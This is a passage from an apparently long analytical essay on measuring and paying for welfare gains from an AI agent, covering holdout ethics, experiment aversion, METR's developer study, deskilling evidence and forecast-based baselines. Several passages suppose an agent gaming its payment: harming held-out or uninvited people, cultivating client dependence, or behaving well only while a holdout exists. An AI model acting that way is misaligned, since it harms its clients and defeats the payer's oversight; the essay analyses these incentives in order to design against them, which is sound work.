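The closest medical parallel is a holdout for the risk scores doctors use to decide whom to treat early. Successful treatment makes high-risk patients look healthier in the records, so a score retrained on those records underestimates the risk of similar patients. Withholding the score from some patients provides data free of this bias. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, accept that equipoise can't justify this for long, since it ends once the score has proved helpful, and there is no reason to use a score that has proved useless. They justify the holdout on the grounds that the score would become less accurate for everybody without it. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe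 predictive model updating*, go further and argue that in many circumstances it is unethical not to use a holdout. A holdout limits the harm from inaccurate predictions to the people in it, while the alternatives spread that harm over the whole population.

A similar argument applies to a welfare agent, because an unchecked agent may learn to raise its payoff in ways that help nobody or harm everybody. In the running example, serving all 10,000 people would produce 30,000 person-points a period, while a 10% holdout reduces this to 27,000. The holdout is therefore worthwhile if the lift would fall below 2.7 points without it. More generally, holding out a fraction h of people is worthwhile if removing the holdout would reduce the lift by more than that fraction. People who didn't yet know their group would then have reason to agree to the draw.

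But the argument is weaker for a welfare payer than for a hospital. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that holdouts have no good alternative. A welfare payer could use a reference forecast or a committed baseline, so it would have to show that these work less well. A welfare agent also earns more when held-out people do badly, whereas no one profits when a patient without a risk score gets sicker. The 27,000 person-points don't include any harm this incentive causes.

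Other objections don't depend on the totals. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* summarizes Stéphane Baele's 2013 list of ethical problems with randomized development programs, which includes treating equal people unequally and using people as means to an end when nobody has asked for their consent. A payer can respond to the first problem by sharing the burden and to the second by asking for consent.

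### Whether people object to the draw

Even if a holdout is justified, the people affected may not accept it. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5, they rated printing the precautions on badges 3.93 on average and putting them on posters 4.35. Other participants gave an average rating of 2.74 to an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other. The same pattern appeared in six of seven scenarios outside hospital care. For example, 19% objected to each of two retirement-plan policies, and 37% objected to an experiment comparing them.

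In the four experiments where the researchers coded people's explanations, 18% of those rating the experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those rating a single policy did so, although the policy's description didn't mention consent either. Healthcare providers reacted much like everyone else.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that most of this pattern is a statistical artifact. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to a random choice between a dairy dessert and a peanut one, even if nobody minds experiments. They reanalyzed the seven non-hospital scenarios by simulating how the same person would have rated both policies. The experiments' average rating was 3.48, about the same as the 3.44 average for the lower-rated policy in each simulated pair.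 They also criticized the hospital scenario because only the experiment's description shows the director choosing not to use a potentially life-saving reminder.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment's average rating was lower than the average rating people gave their less-preferred policy. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. 44% ranked the experiment as the worst option, but 37% ranked it as the best.

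Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, concludes that the effect isn't general. According to *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023), Mažar's team reproduced the effect when they repeated an original study, but based their conclusion on six studies with altered scenarios. Bas and colleagues reply that the altered studies changed too many things at once to show which change mattered, and that some measures in those studies still showed the aversion. The effect therefore seems real in some settings, but nobody can yet predict which.

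A holdout could provoke more opposition than these scenarios did. Meyer and colleagues chose pairs of policies that people found about equally acceptable, whereas a holdout gives one group help and the other nothing. *Critical condition* (2020) reports six studies of corporate experiments and finds that how acceptable people find an experiment depends on its least acceptable policy. In a holdout, that policy is going without the agent. Few people are likely to mind this before launch, when nobody has the agent yet. Taking the agent away from people who rely on it would be much harder to defend, so the payer should draw the holdout at launch.

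The payer also has to be honest about why it withholds the agent. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows which option is better and asking them to help find out. Once the payer knows that the agent works, saying this would be misleading. The payer should then say that it withholds the agent from some people to check what it is paying for.

### Designs that withhold less

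A waiting list gives held-out people the agent after a fixed time, so nobody goes without it permanently. But once the list is empty, the payer no longer has a holdout, and an agent that behaved well while people were waiting can stop doing so. People on the list are also disappointed, and they may put off looking for help elsewhere because they expect the agent soon. Both effects would lower the baseline, so the payer would overpay the agent. A waiting list does give the agent a reason not to harm the people on it, because it will later serve them and lasting harm will reduce its future pay. With a 10% holdout, however, a lasting one-point harm to someone on the list raises the agent's pay by 9 points in each period that person waits and lowers it by only 1 point in each period after that.

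Staggered rollout extends the agent to random groups on successive dates. Chislett and colleagues mention a trial of this kind, which introduced a risk score into primary care in Wales. If the company can't serve everyone at first, the design withholds nothing extra, because some people would have to wait anyway and the design only randomizes the order. If the company could serve everyone, four groups of 2,500 people starting a quarter apart would lose 45,000 person-points in total, compared with 9,000 for a 10% holdout over the same three quarters. The defense also gets weaker as the rollout proceeds. Leverage is 1/3 after the first group starts, 1 after the second and 3 after the third, and no holdout remains after the fourth.

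With short rotating holdouts, the payer randomly picks a new group to go without the agent each quarter. This withholds as much welfare as a fixed holdout of the same size but spreads the loss over more people. However, most held-out people are former clients, so lasting benefits or dependence distort the baseline, as they do when the payer withholds the agent on random occasions. If the agent learns early who was picked, it can also leave their bills in a mess before it stops helping them. A safer version applies only to newcomers, each of whom has a 10% chance of starting three months late. The payer then always has a comparison group that has never used the agent, but can measure the effect of only the first three months of help.

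In an encouragement design, nobody is refused the agent. The payer invites a random half of eligible people, lets the others sign up unprompted, and divides the difference in average scores between the two groups by the difference in use. If 70% of invited people and 40% of the others use the agent, the smallest detectable lift is 3.7 points, compared with 1.1 when the payer withholds the agent from half of the people. The estimate also covers only people who use the agent because of the invitation, and it assumes the invitation affects welfare only through use of the agent.

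An encouragement design would reward the agent for serving its uninvited clients badly. Each point that an uninvited person loses adds 3.7 points to the agent's credit, and 2,000 of the uninvited people are its own clients. To prevent this, the payer would have to send the invitations itself and keep the agent from finding out who received one.

A payer can also withhold the optimization but still provide the service. Held-out people get a plain version of the agent, such as one that the developer never trained on the welfare payoff. Similarly, patients without a risk score in Chislett and colleagues' holdout can still get every treatment. If the plain version provides 2 of the 3 points of lift, a 10% holdout withholds only 1,000 person-points. But the measured lift falls to 1 point, which even a 50% holdout wouldn't reliably detect. The comparison also won't show harm that both versions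 cause equally. The company could increase its pay by making the plain version worse, so the payer should keep a frozen copy and run it independently.

Stopping rules end the holdout once the evidence is strong enough, as equipoise requires. The payer should set the threshold in advance and make it stricter than usual, because each additional check increases the risk of a false positive. If an agent has no effect, testing at the usual 5% level after each of five equal batches of data will wrongly find one about 14% of the time. After the holdout ends, the payer needs another baseline, and an agent that can tell it has ended has less reason to behave. A payer could instead shrink the holdout and enlarge it again whenever the company substantially changes the agent. Such a change makes the agent's benefit uncertain again, so equipoise may permit a new test.

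### Consent, exemptions and fairness

Asking only held-out people for consent would spoil the comparison. Chislett and colleagues point out that volunteers for a holdout would probably not be representative, and that some groups might volunteer more than others and bear more of any harm. They think randomly withholding risk scores without consent can be defensible if it risks no immediate serious harm, but they warn this could damage trust in the health system.

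A welfare payer can avoid much of this problem by asking everyone before the draw. Applicants would learn that they might have to wait, for how long and why. (A later section covers Medicare's wording.) Anyone who refuses should still get the agent, because otherwise the choice is hardly free. If half of the 10,000 people agree, the payer can draw its 1,000 held-out people from those 5,000. The standard error rises only from 0.67 to 0.71 points, although the result may not apply to people who refused. Held-out people should be free to leave and start using the agent, but the payer should still count their scores in the holdout.

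Some people should never be eligible for random assignment to a holdout. Chislett and colleagues contrast two risk scores. SPARRA predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland over the next year, and doctors weigh it alongside much else, so withholding it probably does little harm. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of a life-threatening condition. They consider withholding it a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, because patients that ill are in no state to give it. In Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' model, the cost of withholding is infinite when nobody may go without the score, and this rules out a holdout of any size.

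For a welfare agent, the payer should exempt people in danger, such as those at risk of suicide or eviction, before the random draw. Exempting them afterwards biases the baseline, just as selective dropout does. If the payer stopped counting the unhappiest tenth of the holdout, a true lift of 3 points would appear as a loss of 0.9 points. If someone in the holdout gets into danger later, the payer should arrange help immediately but keep counting their score. The agent must not decide who is in danger, because it could use exemptions to keep people who are likely to do well out of the holdout. Exempting people before the draw does, however, leave the payer without a holdout to show whether the agent helps those who need it most.

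Fairness also depends on how often the same people go without the agent. With a permanent 10% holdout, a tenth of the people bear the whole burden. Drawing a new 10% at random each quarter spreads the burden, but unevenly. After ten quarters, 35% of people would never have been in the holdout, while 7% would have been in it at least three times. Taking turns would give everyone one quarter without the agent, but towards the end the agent could work out who was next. Keeping the random draws but limiting each person to, say, two quarters in the holdout would prevent the worst cases and be harder to predict than taking turns.

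Withholding the agent from whole towns treats neighbors alike, but Chislett and colleagues warn that it can make care depend on where people live. If the same poor towns go without the agent year after year, the payer adds to an existing disadvantage. To avoid this, the payer can group towns by income before randomly choosing which ones go without the agent, and exempt those that recently did.

The payer could also compensate held-out people. At its own rate of $10 a point, the 3 points each of them misses are worth $30 a period. The money could make them happier and raise the baseline, so the payer should not announce or pay it until they have answered the last questionnaire.

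## When almost nobody is without AI help

A holdout needs people who will go without the agent. Such people become harder to find once AI help is part of everyday life, as METR found when it tried to repeat an experiment on software developers.

### METR's second experiment

In an early 2025 study by METR, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without it, and took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) describes a second round, which began that August with newer tools. Developers listed each task they meant to do, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took. The data cover more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the original study. Those 10 now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less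 to 9% more.

METR doesn't trust these estimates. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR expects the missing people and tasks to be the ones AI helps most, so it thinks the real speedup is probably larger than its estimates.

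A reanalysis of the data supports METR's view of the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. These expectations are still a rough guide, since METR's earlier study showed that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite unreliable.

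The same selection would distort payments for welfare improvement. Suppose half of the eligible people would gain 5 points from an agent and half would gain 1 point, for an average of 3. If 20% of the first group and 80% of the second agree to a random draw, the average gain among those who agree is 1.8 points. A payer who applied that result to everyone would underpay the agent by 40%.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more developers to comply. It is also considering assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would discourage more of them from joining and make effects harder to detect. METR also plans to use questionnaires and records of how developers use AI.

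Estimates made without an untreated group can differ greatly from experimental results. According to The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026), METR published a survey in May in which developers said AI made them twice as valuable to their organizations. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. These figures cover different people and later tools than the experiment, so they don't contradict it. But if payment were based on such methods, it would depend on their assumptions, and the company running the agent would have a reason to argue for assumptions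 that raised the estimate.

### Too few untreated people, or untreated people with another AI

If nearly everyone wants the agent, the payer may not have enough people for a holdout. Suppose only 3% of the 10,000 people in the running example agree to a draw, and the payer withholds the agent from half of them. With 150 people in each group, the payer could reliably detect only a lift of 6.5 points or more. Extending the draw to more cities or pooling results over several years would reduce the error but wouldn't make the volunteers more typical.

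A payer may also have plenty of people without the agent who all use some other AI. If a free chatbot gives them 2 of the 3 points that the agent would provide, the measured lift is 1 point. This is the right result if the contract includes existing apps in the baseline, since the payer shouldn't pay for what people can get for free. But to reliably detect a 1-point lift, the payer would have to withhold the agent from more than 3,100 people, no matter how many people receive it.

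The comparison gives the wrong answer if the chatbot used by people in the holdout is another product of the same company, or if it gives them advice that the agent produced, because the payer is then comparing the agent partly with itself. A contract should therefore list which AI services people can use and still count as "without the agent", and the payer should ask people in both groups what they use. Forbidding all AI, as METR did for some tasks, would instead measure how much people gain from AI in general.

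### Why withdrawal measures dependence

Once most people have the agent, the easiest way to form a holdout is to take it away from some of them, but their scores then include any lasting effects of having used it. Suppose people who never had the agent would score 60 on welfare, and clients score 63. Clients have stopped keeping track of their own bills and appointments, so those who lose the agent fall to 54. The payer credits the agent with 63 − 54 = 9 points, but only 3 of these are true lift (63 − 60). The other 6 are dependence (60 − 54). With 9,000 people served at $10 per point per person, the payer owes $810,000 instead of $270,000.

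The agent could raise its lift further by making clients more dependent on it. It might keep their passwords to itself, fill in forms without explaining them, or let them lose touch with the relatives who used to help. With a 10% holdout, each client has a 10% chance of losing the agent, and each point that a held-out person loses adds 9 points of credit. Making a client one point worse off if they lose the agent therefore earns 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 points on average. Making the same client one point better off, but only while the agent is there, also earns 0.9 points, because the client has a 90% chance of keeping it. Hiding the list of held-out people doesn't prevent this, because the agent can make everyone dependent before the draw.

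An agent earns nothing for teaching its clients to manage without it. If budgeting lessons raise a client's welfare by 2 points whether or not the agent is still there, they raise both groups' averages equally, and the measured lift stays the same.

The measured lift also depends on how long help is withdrawn. If people recover from 54 to 60 within three months, a payer who measures after a week will count most of the temporary drop from dependence as lift, while one who waits three months will find the true lift of 3 points. But waiting leaves people without help they have come to rely on.

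### Do people get worse at managing without AI?

The 6 points of dependence are an assumption. No study has measured how overall welfare changes when people lose an agent that has worked for them for months. In the two-week experiment by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI assistants reduced loneliness. However, there is evidence about narrower skills.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a randomized trial in high-school mathematics. The trial ran in fall 2023 at a Turkish school, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practiced with a version of ChatGPT that would answer anything, some with a tutor version that gave hints, and the rest without AI. Students with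 the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, and students with the tutor solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

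These students probably missed the practice that would have built the skill, rather than losing a skill they already had. Either way, former users do worse than people who never had the AI, so a payer who compared current users with former users would set a lower baseline for the ordinary chatbot than for the tutor. In this trial the tutor also helped students more during practice, but the agent that leaves its clients better able to cope without it won't always be the one that helps them most while they use it.

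Adults show a similar effect after only 10 to 15 minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Some had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the answers, until the researchers removed it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI then solved 57% of fraction problems, compared with 74% for people who never had it. This gap probably overstates the effect, because the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. That removed weak participants from the group without AI, while weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying its answers.

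A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to 71% versus 77%. In a third, on reading comprehension, it was 76% versus 89%. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. Participants in the experiments took the final test immediately and received the same pay regardless of their scores, so the results can't show whether the effect would last or whether it would appear when something was at stake.

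The closest real case to a withdrawal holdout comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. After the centers introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The table shows the share of examinations that found an adenoma alongside the example above.

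| | Before AI, or never had it | With AI | Without it, after using it | Apparent gain from AI | Gain compared with before, or never having it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare example (points) | 60 | 63 | 54 | 9 | 3 |
| Polish colonoscopies (%) | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 | About 3 | About −3 |

A payer who compared AI days with non-AI days would have credited the AI with finding adenomas in an extra 3% of examinations. But even with the AI on, the doctors did worse than in the months before it was introduced, although both differences could be due to chance. The fall in unaided detection from 28.4% to 22.4% is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because their control groups might have included doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

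There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening program during the study, so the centers could examine more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months, and suggests their habits may have changed instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and finds the claim about earlier trials hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had already used AI.

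van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, object to treating the change simply as a loss. They argue that doctors may put less effort into what the AI does well and more into other parts of the examination, which becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't maintain the skills needed when the AI fails. That may be right for patients, and relying on an agent may likewise be sensible for its clients. It still gives the payer no reason to count their reliance as improvement. In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

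A larger study has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after the AI period was no better than their rate before it. Because the phases came in a fixed order, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the experience that trainees gained over many months. Some trainees also did few examinations in the final phase.

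Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped completely. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once the AI is gone. If so, switching an agent off for single days or weeks is an especially poor way to measure its baseline, because clients know it will soon be back and have no reason to relearn anything. The evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

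### Other comparison groups

A payer can avoid measuring dependence by making randomly chosen newcomers start a few months late, as in the previous section. This measures only the benefit to newcomers in their first few months. If the payer uses that figure to pay for all clients, the agent will earn most by giving newcomers its full attention and neglecting everyone else. The payer should therefore use it to pay only for newcomers' first few months, or keep a few newcomers waiting longer to see whether the benefit lasts.

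This works while enough newcomers arrive. If 500 arrive each quarter and half of them start late, the payer needs nine months of newcomers to reliably detect a 3-point lift. If only 100 arrive each quarter, it needs three and a half years of newcomers. When newcomers are that rare, they may also be unusual people, such as those who resisted using the agent until they got into trouble.

Even when everyone has AI, a payer can still compare the agent with an earlier version or a minimal assistant, and pay for the improvement over it. A payer who measured the original lift before adoption spread can add later improvements to it. Suppose the original holdout found a lift of 3 points with a standard error of 0.67, and three upgrades each add 1 point, each measured by giving half of 10,000 people the older version. The total is 6 points, with a standard error of about 1, but it assumes the original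 3 points still hold. If free chatbots have improved since, people without the agent would be better off now than they were then, so the total overstates the lift. The payer can keep pricing upgrades this way indefinitely, but shouldn't trust the total after a few years of fast progress in AI.

The older version also gets worse as websites and benefit rules change. Moving existing clients back to it takes away features they rely on, so part of the measured difference again reflects their dependence on those features. Assigning versions to new clients avoids this dependence problem as long as new clients keep arriving.

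The payer could instead vary how much help people get, for example by having the agent handle all of some clients' bills and half of other clients'. The payer then pays the agent for the additional help, and the method works at any level of adoption. But it can't directly measure how people would fare with no help. If clients with full help score 63 and those with half score 62, extrapolating in a straight line gives a score of 61 without help and a lift of 2 points. If the first half of the help does more good than the second, the score without help could be 60 and the lift 3. The agent could also inflate this estimate by saving its most useful help for clients who get full service.

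Varying the kind of help is more useful for measuring dependence. The payer could randomly assign some clients to a version that explains each step and others to a version that does everything for them, then switch both off for a short time. If scores fell only to 59 among clients who had the explanations but to 54 among the others, at least 5 of the 9 points credited to the version that does everything would be dependence, and the payer could deduct them.

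A long-term panel is the most direct way to measure how people fare without the agent. Before launch, the payer recruits people who agree to be randomly assigned either to have the agent or to go without it for several years, and pays both groups the same for taking part. The agent's payment then reflects how much it improves welfare among people who are willing to go without it. The held-out members have never used the agent, so their scores don't include the effects of losing it, although they may well use other AI.

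A panel will gradually run into METR's problem. If 1,000 people start without the agent and 15% of those remaining leave each year, fewer than 360 will be left after seven years, too few to reliably detect 3 points. The people who leave will probably be those who expect to gain most, so the panel may become unrepresentative well before it becomes too small. Recruiting new members each year keeps up the numbers and lets the payer track the share of people who agree to the draw. If that share falls from a half to a tenth, the result no longer describes most of the agent's clients.

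## Having a separate model forecast the baseline

When few people are willing to go without the agent, a payer can base the payment on a reference forecast, which is a separate model's prediction of how clients would have fared without the agent. Nobody has to go without help, and the agent gains nothing by harming people it doesn't serve.

### Making the forecast

The payer could proceed as follows:

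1. Define the outcome to predict, such as a person's average score on the payer's questionnaire over the next year if nobody had ever deployed the agent. The definition should say which apps and services people would still have.
2. Collect data on people without the agent, including facts about them at one date and their scores over the following year.
3. Train a model on most of these people and test it on the rest.
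4. Freeze the model, so that nobody can adjust it once payments depend on it.
5. Before the agent starts work, collect the same facts about each new client, make the forecast and store it where nobody can change it.
6. A year later, subtract each client's forecast from the client's score, add up the differences and pay for the total.

Someone other than the agent's developer should carry out all six steps, since whoever trains the model can lower the baseline by choosing gloomier data. (The next section covers how the agent itself could influence the forecast.)

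Which baseline the model forecasts depends on its training data. It forecasts no-agent welfare, Y0*, if it is trained on data from before the launch or from places the agent has never reached. If the data come from people without the agent in towns where the agent already operates, the model forecasts comparison welfare, Y0, which includes any harm the agent has done to those people.

The people in the training data should also resemble future clients. Many people look for help when things are going unusually badly, then partly recover on their own. A model trained on people whose scores are always low would not predict that recovery and would set the baseline too low. Data from past applicants to similar services would be better.

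### Predicted outcomes in clinical trials

The closest working precedent is PROCOVA (prognostic covariate adjustment), which Unlearn.AI developed for clinical trials. A model trained on data from past patients uses each participant's data from before randomization to predict how they would do on a placebo. This prediction is their prognostic score. When the trial ends, researchers use a regression to compare the treated and untreated groups, adjusting for differences in these scores.

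In *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (2020), Schuler, Walsh and colleagues at Unlearn.AI applied this to an Alzheimer's trial that had randomly assigned 402 people to a dietary supplement or a placebo. They trained a model on data from 6,919 earlier patients to use 37 facts about each person, such as age, blood pressure and earlier test results, to predict how much that person's score on a cognitive test would change over 18 months.

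The reduction in trial size depends on the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. A score with correlation ρ explains a share ρ² of the variance, and the number of participants needed is proportional to the remaining variance, so the trial can be smaller by about ρ². In the historical data the correlation was 0.44, which implies a reduction of about 19%. A fuller calculation gave a reduction of 20%, from 402 people to 321. Schuler and colleagues expect reductions of 10% to 30% from good models, although they base this range on what they call folk wisdom among biostatisticians.

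In the reanalysis of the trial itself, most of the gain in precision came from a simpler method, ordinary adjustment for the 37 facts. This narrowed the 95% interval for the supplement's effect from ±2.02 points to ±1.72, and adding the prognostic score narrowed it further to ±1.69. A welfare payer may likewise find that adjusting for clients' earlier questionnaire scores provides most of the benefit.

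Other tests have found savings toward the lower end of the claimed range. *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology* (Wang, Florian and colleagues, 2025), a study by the drug company AbbVie and Unlearn.AI, used data from 453 patients with early Alzheimer's. The correlations were 0.36 and 0.31 for two outcomes, and the potential saving was 5% to 10%. *How to improve statistical power in a trial with SCA2 patients*, on a rare neurological disease, reports a best case of 14.5%, or six fewer patients in a trial of 45. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) combined predictions from large general-purpose AI models with data from several randomized experiments and found savings of up to 20%.

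### What European regulators accepted

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, accepted PROCOVA for the main analysis of mid- and late-stage trials whose outcome is a continuous measurement. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) requires researchers to develop the score from data independent of the trial and specify it in advance. They must show that the historical data are relevant to the new trial's patients and that the score should do better than ordinary adjustment. They must also plan for the model performing worse than it did in testing. One way is to multiply the expected correlation by a deflation factor, which can be close to 1 after extensive tests on outside data but might be 0.5 if researchers built and tested the model on the same data.

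The EMA did not approve any general method for building the model. It warned that old data may stop predicting untreated patients' outcomes when the available treatments change. Unlearn.AI chose Alzheimer's as its first target partly because standard care had hardly changed in 17 years. A welfare payer can't count on similar stability, since the economy changes from year to year and free chatbots keep improving.

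Few companies seem to use such scores when they apply for approval. European regulators said at a May 2026 meeting that they had seen only a few submissions that combine many measurements into a single score, according to notes published by EFSPI (2026), a federation of statisticians in the drug industry.

### Why a trial keeps its control group

A PROCOVA trial has a prediction for every participant but still gives some of them a placebo, because comparing the groups protects the trial from a bad model. If the model's predictions are too pessimistic, they are too pessimistic for both groups, and the error cancels when researchers compare the groups. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) adds that this works because the model makes its predictions without any information about the treatment. According to the EMA, the quality of the model's predictions doesn't affect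 the accuracy of the estimated effect on average or the rate of false positives.

A poor model can still make the estimate noisier. Schuler and colleagues proved that adding the score never increases the error in large trials if the regression lets the score have a different coefficient in each group. But in simulations of finite trials, *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024) found that the score could make the estimate less accurate than one from the trial's data alone when historical outcomes followed a different pattern from those in the trial.

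A payer who subtracts forecasts without a holdout has no control group to correct them, so any average error in the forecasts becomes an error in the payment. *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials* (2026) examines trials that use forecasts in place of a control group. These trials must rely on assumptions that randomization would make unnecessary.

### Bias does not average out

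A forecast can be wrong about individuals and still give an accurate average. Suppose a forecast explains 64% of the variance in people's scores (a correlation of 0.8) and typically misses a person's score by 12 points. If the misses are random, they largely cancel, and the average over 10,000 people is typically off by 0.12 points. But if the forecasts are also 2 points too low on average, the forecast average will be about 2 points too low however many people the agent serves.

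| People served | Payment error from random misses, at $10 a point | Unearned payment from forecasts 2 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±$1,200 | $2,000 |
| 10,000 | ±$12,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 million | ±$120,000 | $20 million |

If the forecasts were 2 points too low, an agent that did nothing for 10,000 clients would earn $200,000, two-thirds of what an agent would deserve for a true lift of 3 points. If the forecasts were 2 points too high, an agent that produced a 3-point lift would be credited with only 1 point.

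Giving a model more information about each person doesn't necessarily remove bias from estimates based on its predictions. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a profile of about 127,000 characters on each participant in two experiments on how people respond to opt-in and opt-out choices. The model predicted what each participant would do under both the opt-in and opt-out versions. The effects estimated from these predictions alone were −28 percentage points for organ donation and −20 for green energy, and both estimates were substantially biased.

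Clients also share an economy, so a forecaster that fails to foresee a recession will be wrong about all of them in the same direction. Similarly, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts attribute this to one large error affecting many related questions. Asking more questions of that kind wouldn't make the average more accurate.

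### Correcting the forecast with a small holdout

A payer can remove the bias by withholding the agent from a few randomly chosen people and making forecasts for them too. It subtracts each person's forecast, f, from the person's actual score and compares the two groups:

lift = average of (Y1 − f) among clients − average of (Y0 − f) among held-out people.

If all the forecasts are 2 points too low, both averages are 2 points too high, and the difference between them is still correct. In the running example, the forecasts would average 58. Clients would score 63, or 5 points above their forecasts, and held-out people would score 60, or 2 points above theirs. The measured lift would be 5 − 2 = 3 points.

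The forecast also makes the holdout more precise, because the comparison now includes only the variation that the forecast doesn't explain. Without forecasts, the variance is 20² = 400. A forecast that explains 64% of it leaves 0.36 × 400 = 144, so the standard deviation falls from 20 to 12. With 100 people held out and 9,900 served, the standard error is

12 × √(1/9,900 + 1/100) = 1.2 points,

compared with 2.0 points without the forecast. The table shows how the result depends on the quality of the forecast.

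| Share of variance explained | Leftover standard deviation (points) | Standard error with 100 held out (points) | People to hold out to reliably detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2.0 | 360 |
| 10% | 19.0 | 1.9 | 320 |
| 30% | 16.7 | 1.7 | 250 |
| 49% | 14.3 | 1.4 | 180 |
| 64% | 12 | 1.2 | 130 |

The 64% is well above the roughly 10% to 20% of the variance that the clinical models explained, but those models predicted changes in a patient's condition, which are harder to predict than its level. If earlier welfare scores correlate with later ones at 0.7, they alone explain 49%, so the forecast reduces the number of people held out only from 180 to 130.

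A payer who plans around a good forecast may hold out too few people. If the payer expects a correlation of 0.8 but has tested the model only on its training data, EMA's deflation factor, if set at 0.5, would reduce the expected correlation to 0.4. The forecast would then explain 16% of the variance, and the payer would need to hold out about 300 people instead of 130.

Simple subtraction can even add noise. If forecasts expected to have a correlation of 0.8 had one of only 0.3, subtracting them would raise the standard deviation to 21.5. A regression like PROCOVA's avoids this by estimating how much weight to give the forecast. Here the weight would be about 0.4, and the standard deviation would be 19.1.

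### The link to prediction-powered inference

Statisticians use the same correction when they have predictions for many cases but actual outcomes for only a few. This method, prediction-powered inference, takes the average prediction and adds the average error in the cases with known outcomes. For a welfare payer, it gives

baseline = average forecast for clients + average of (Y0 − f) among held-out people,

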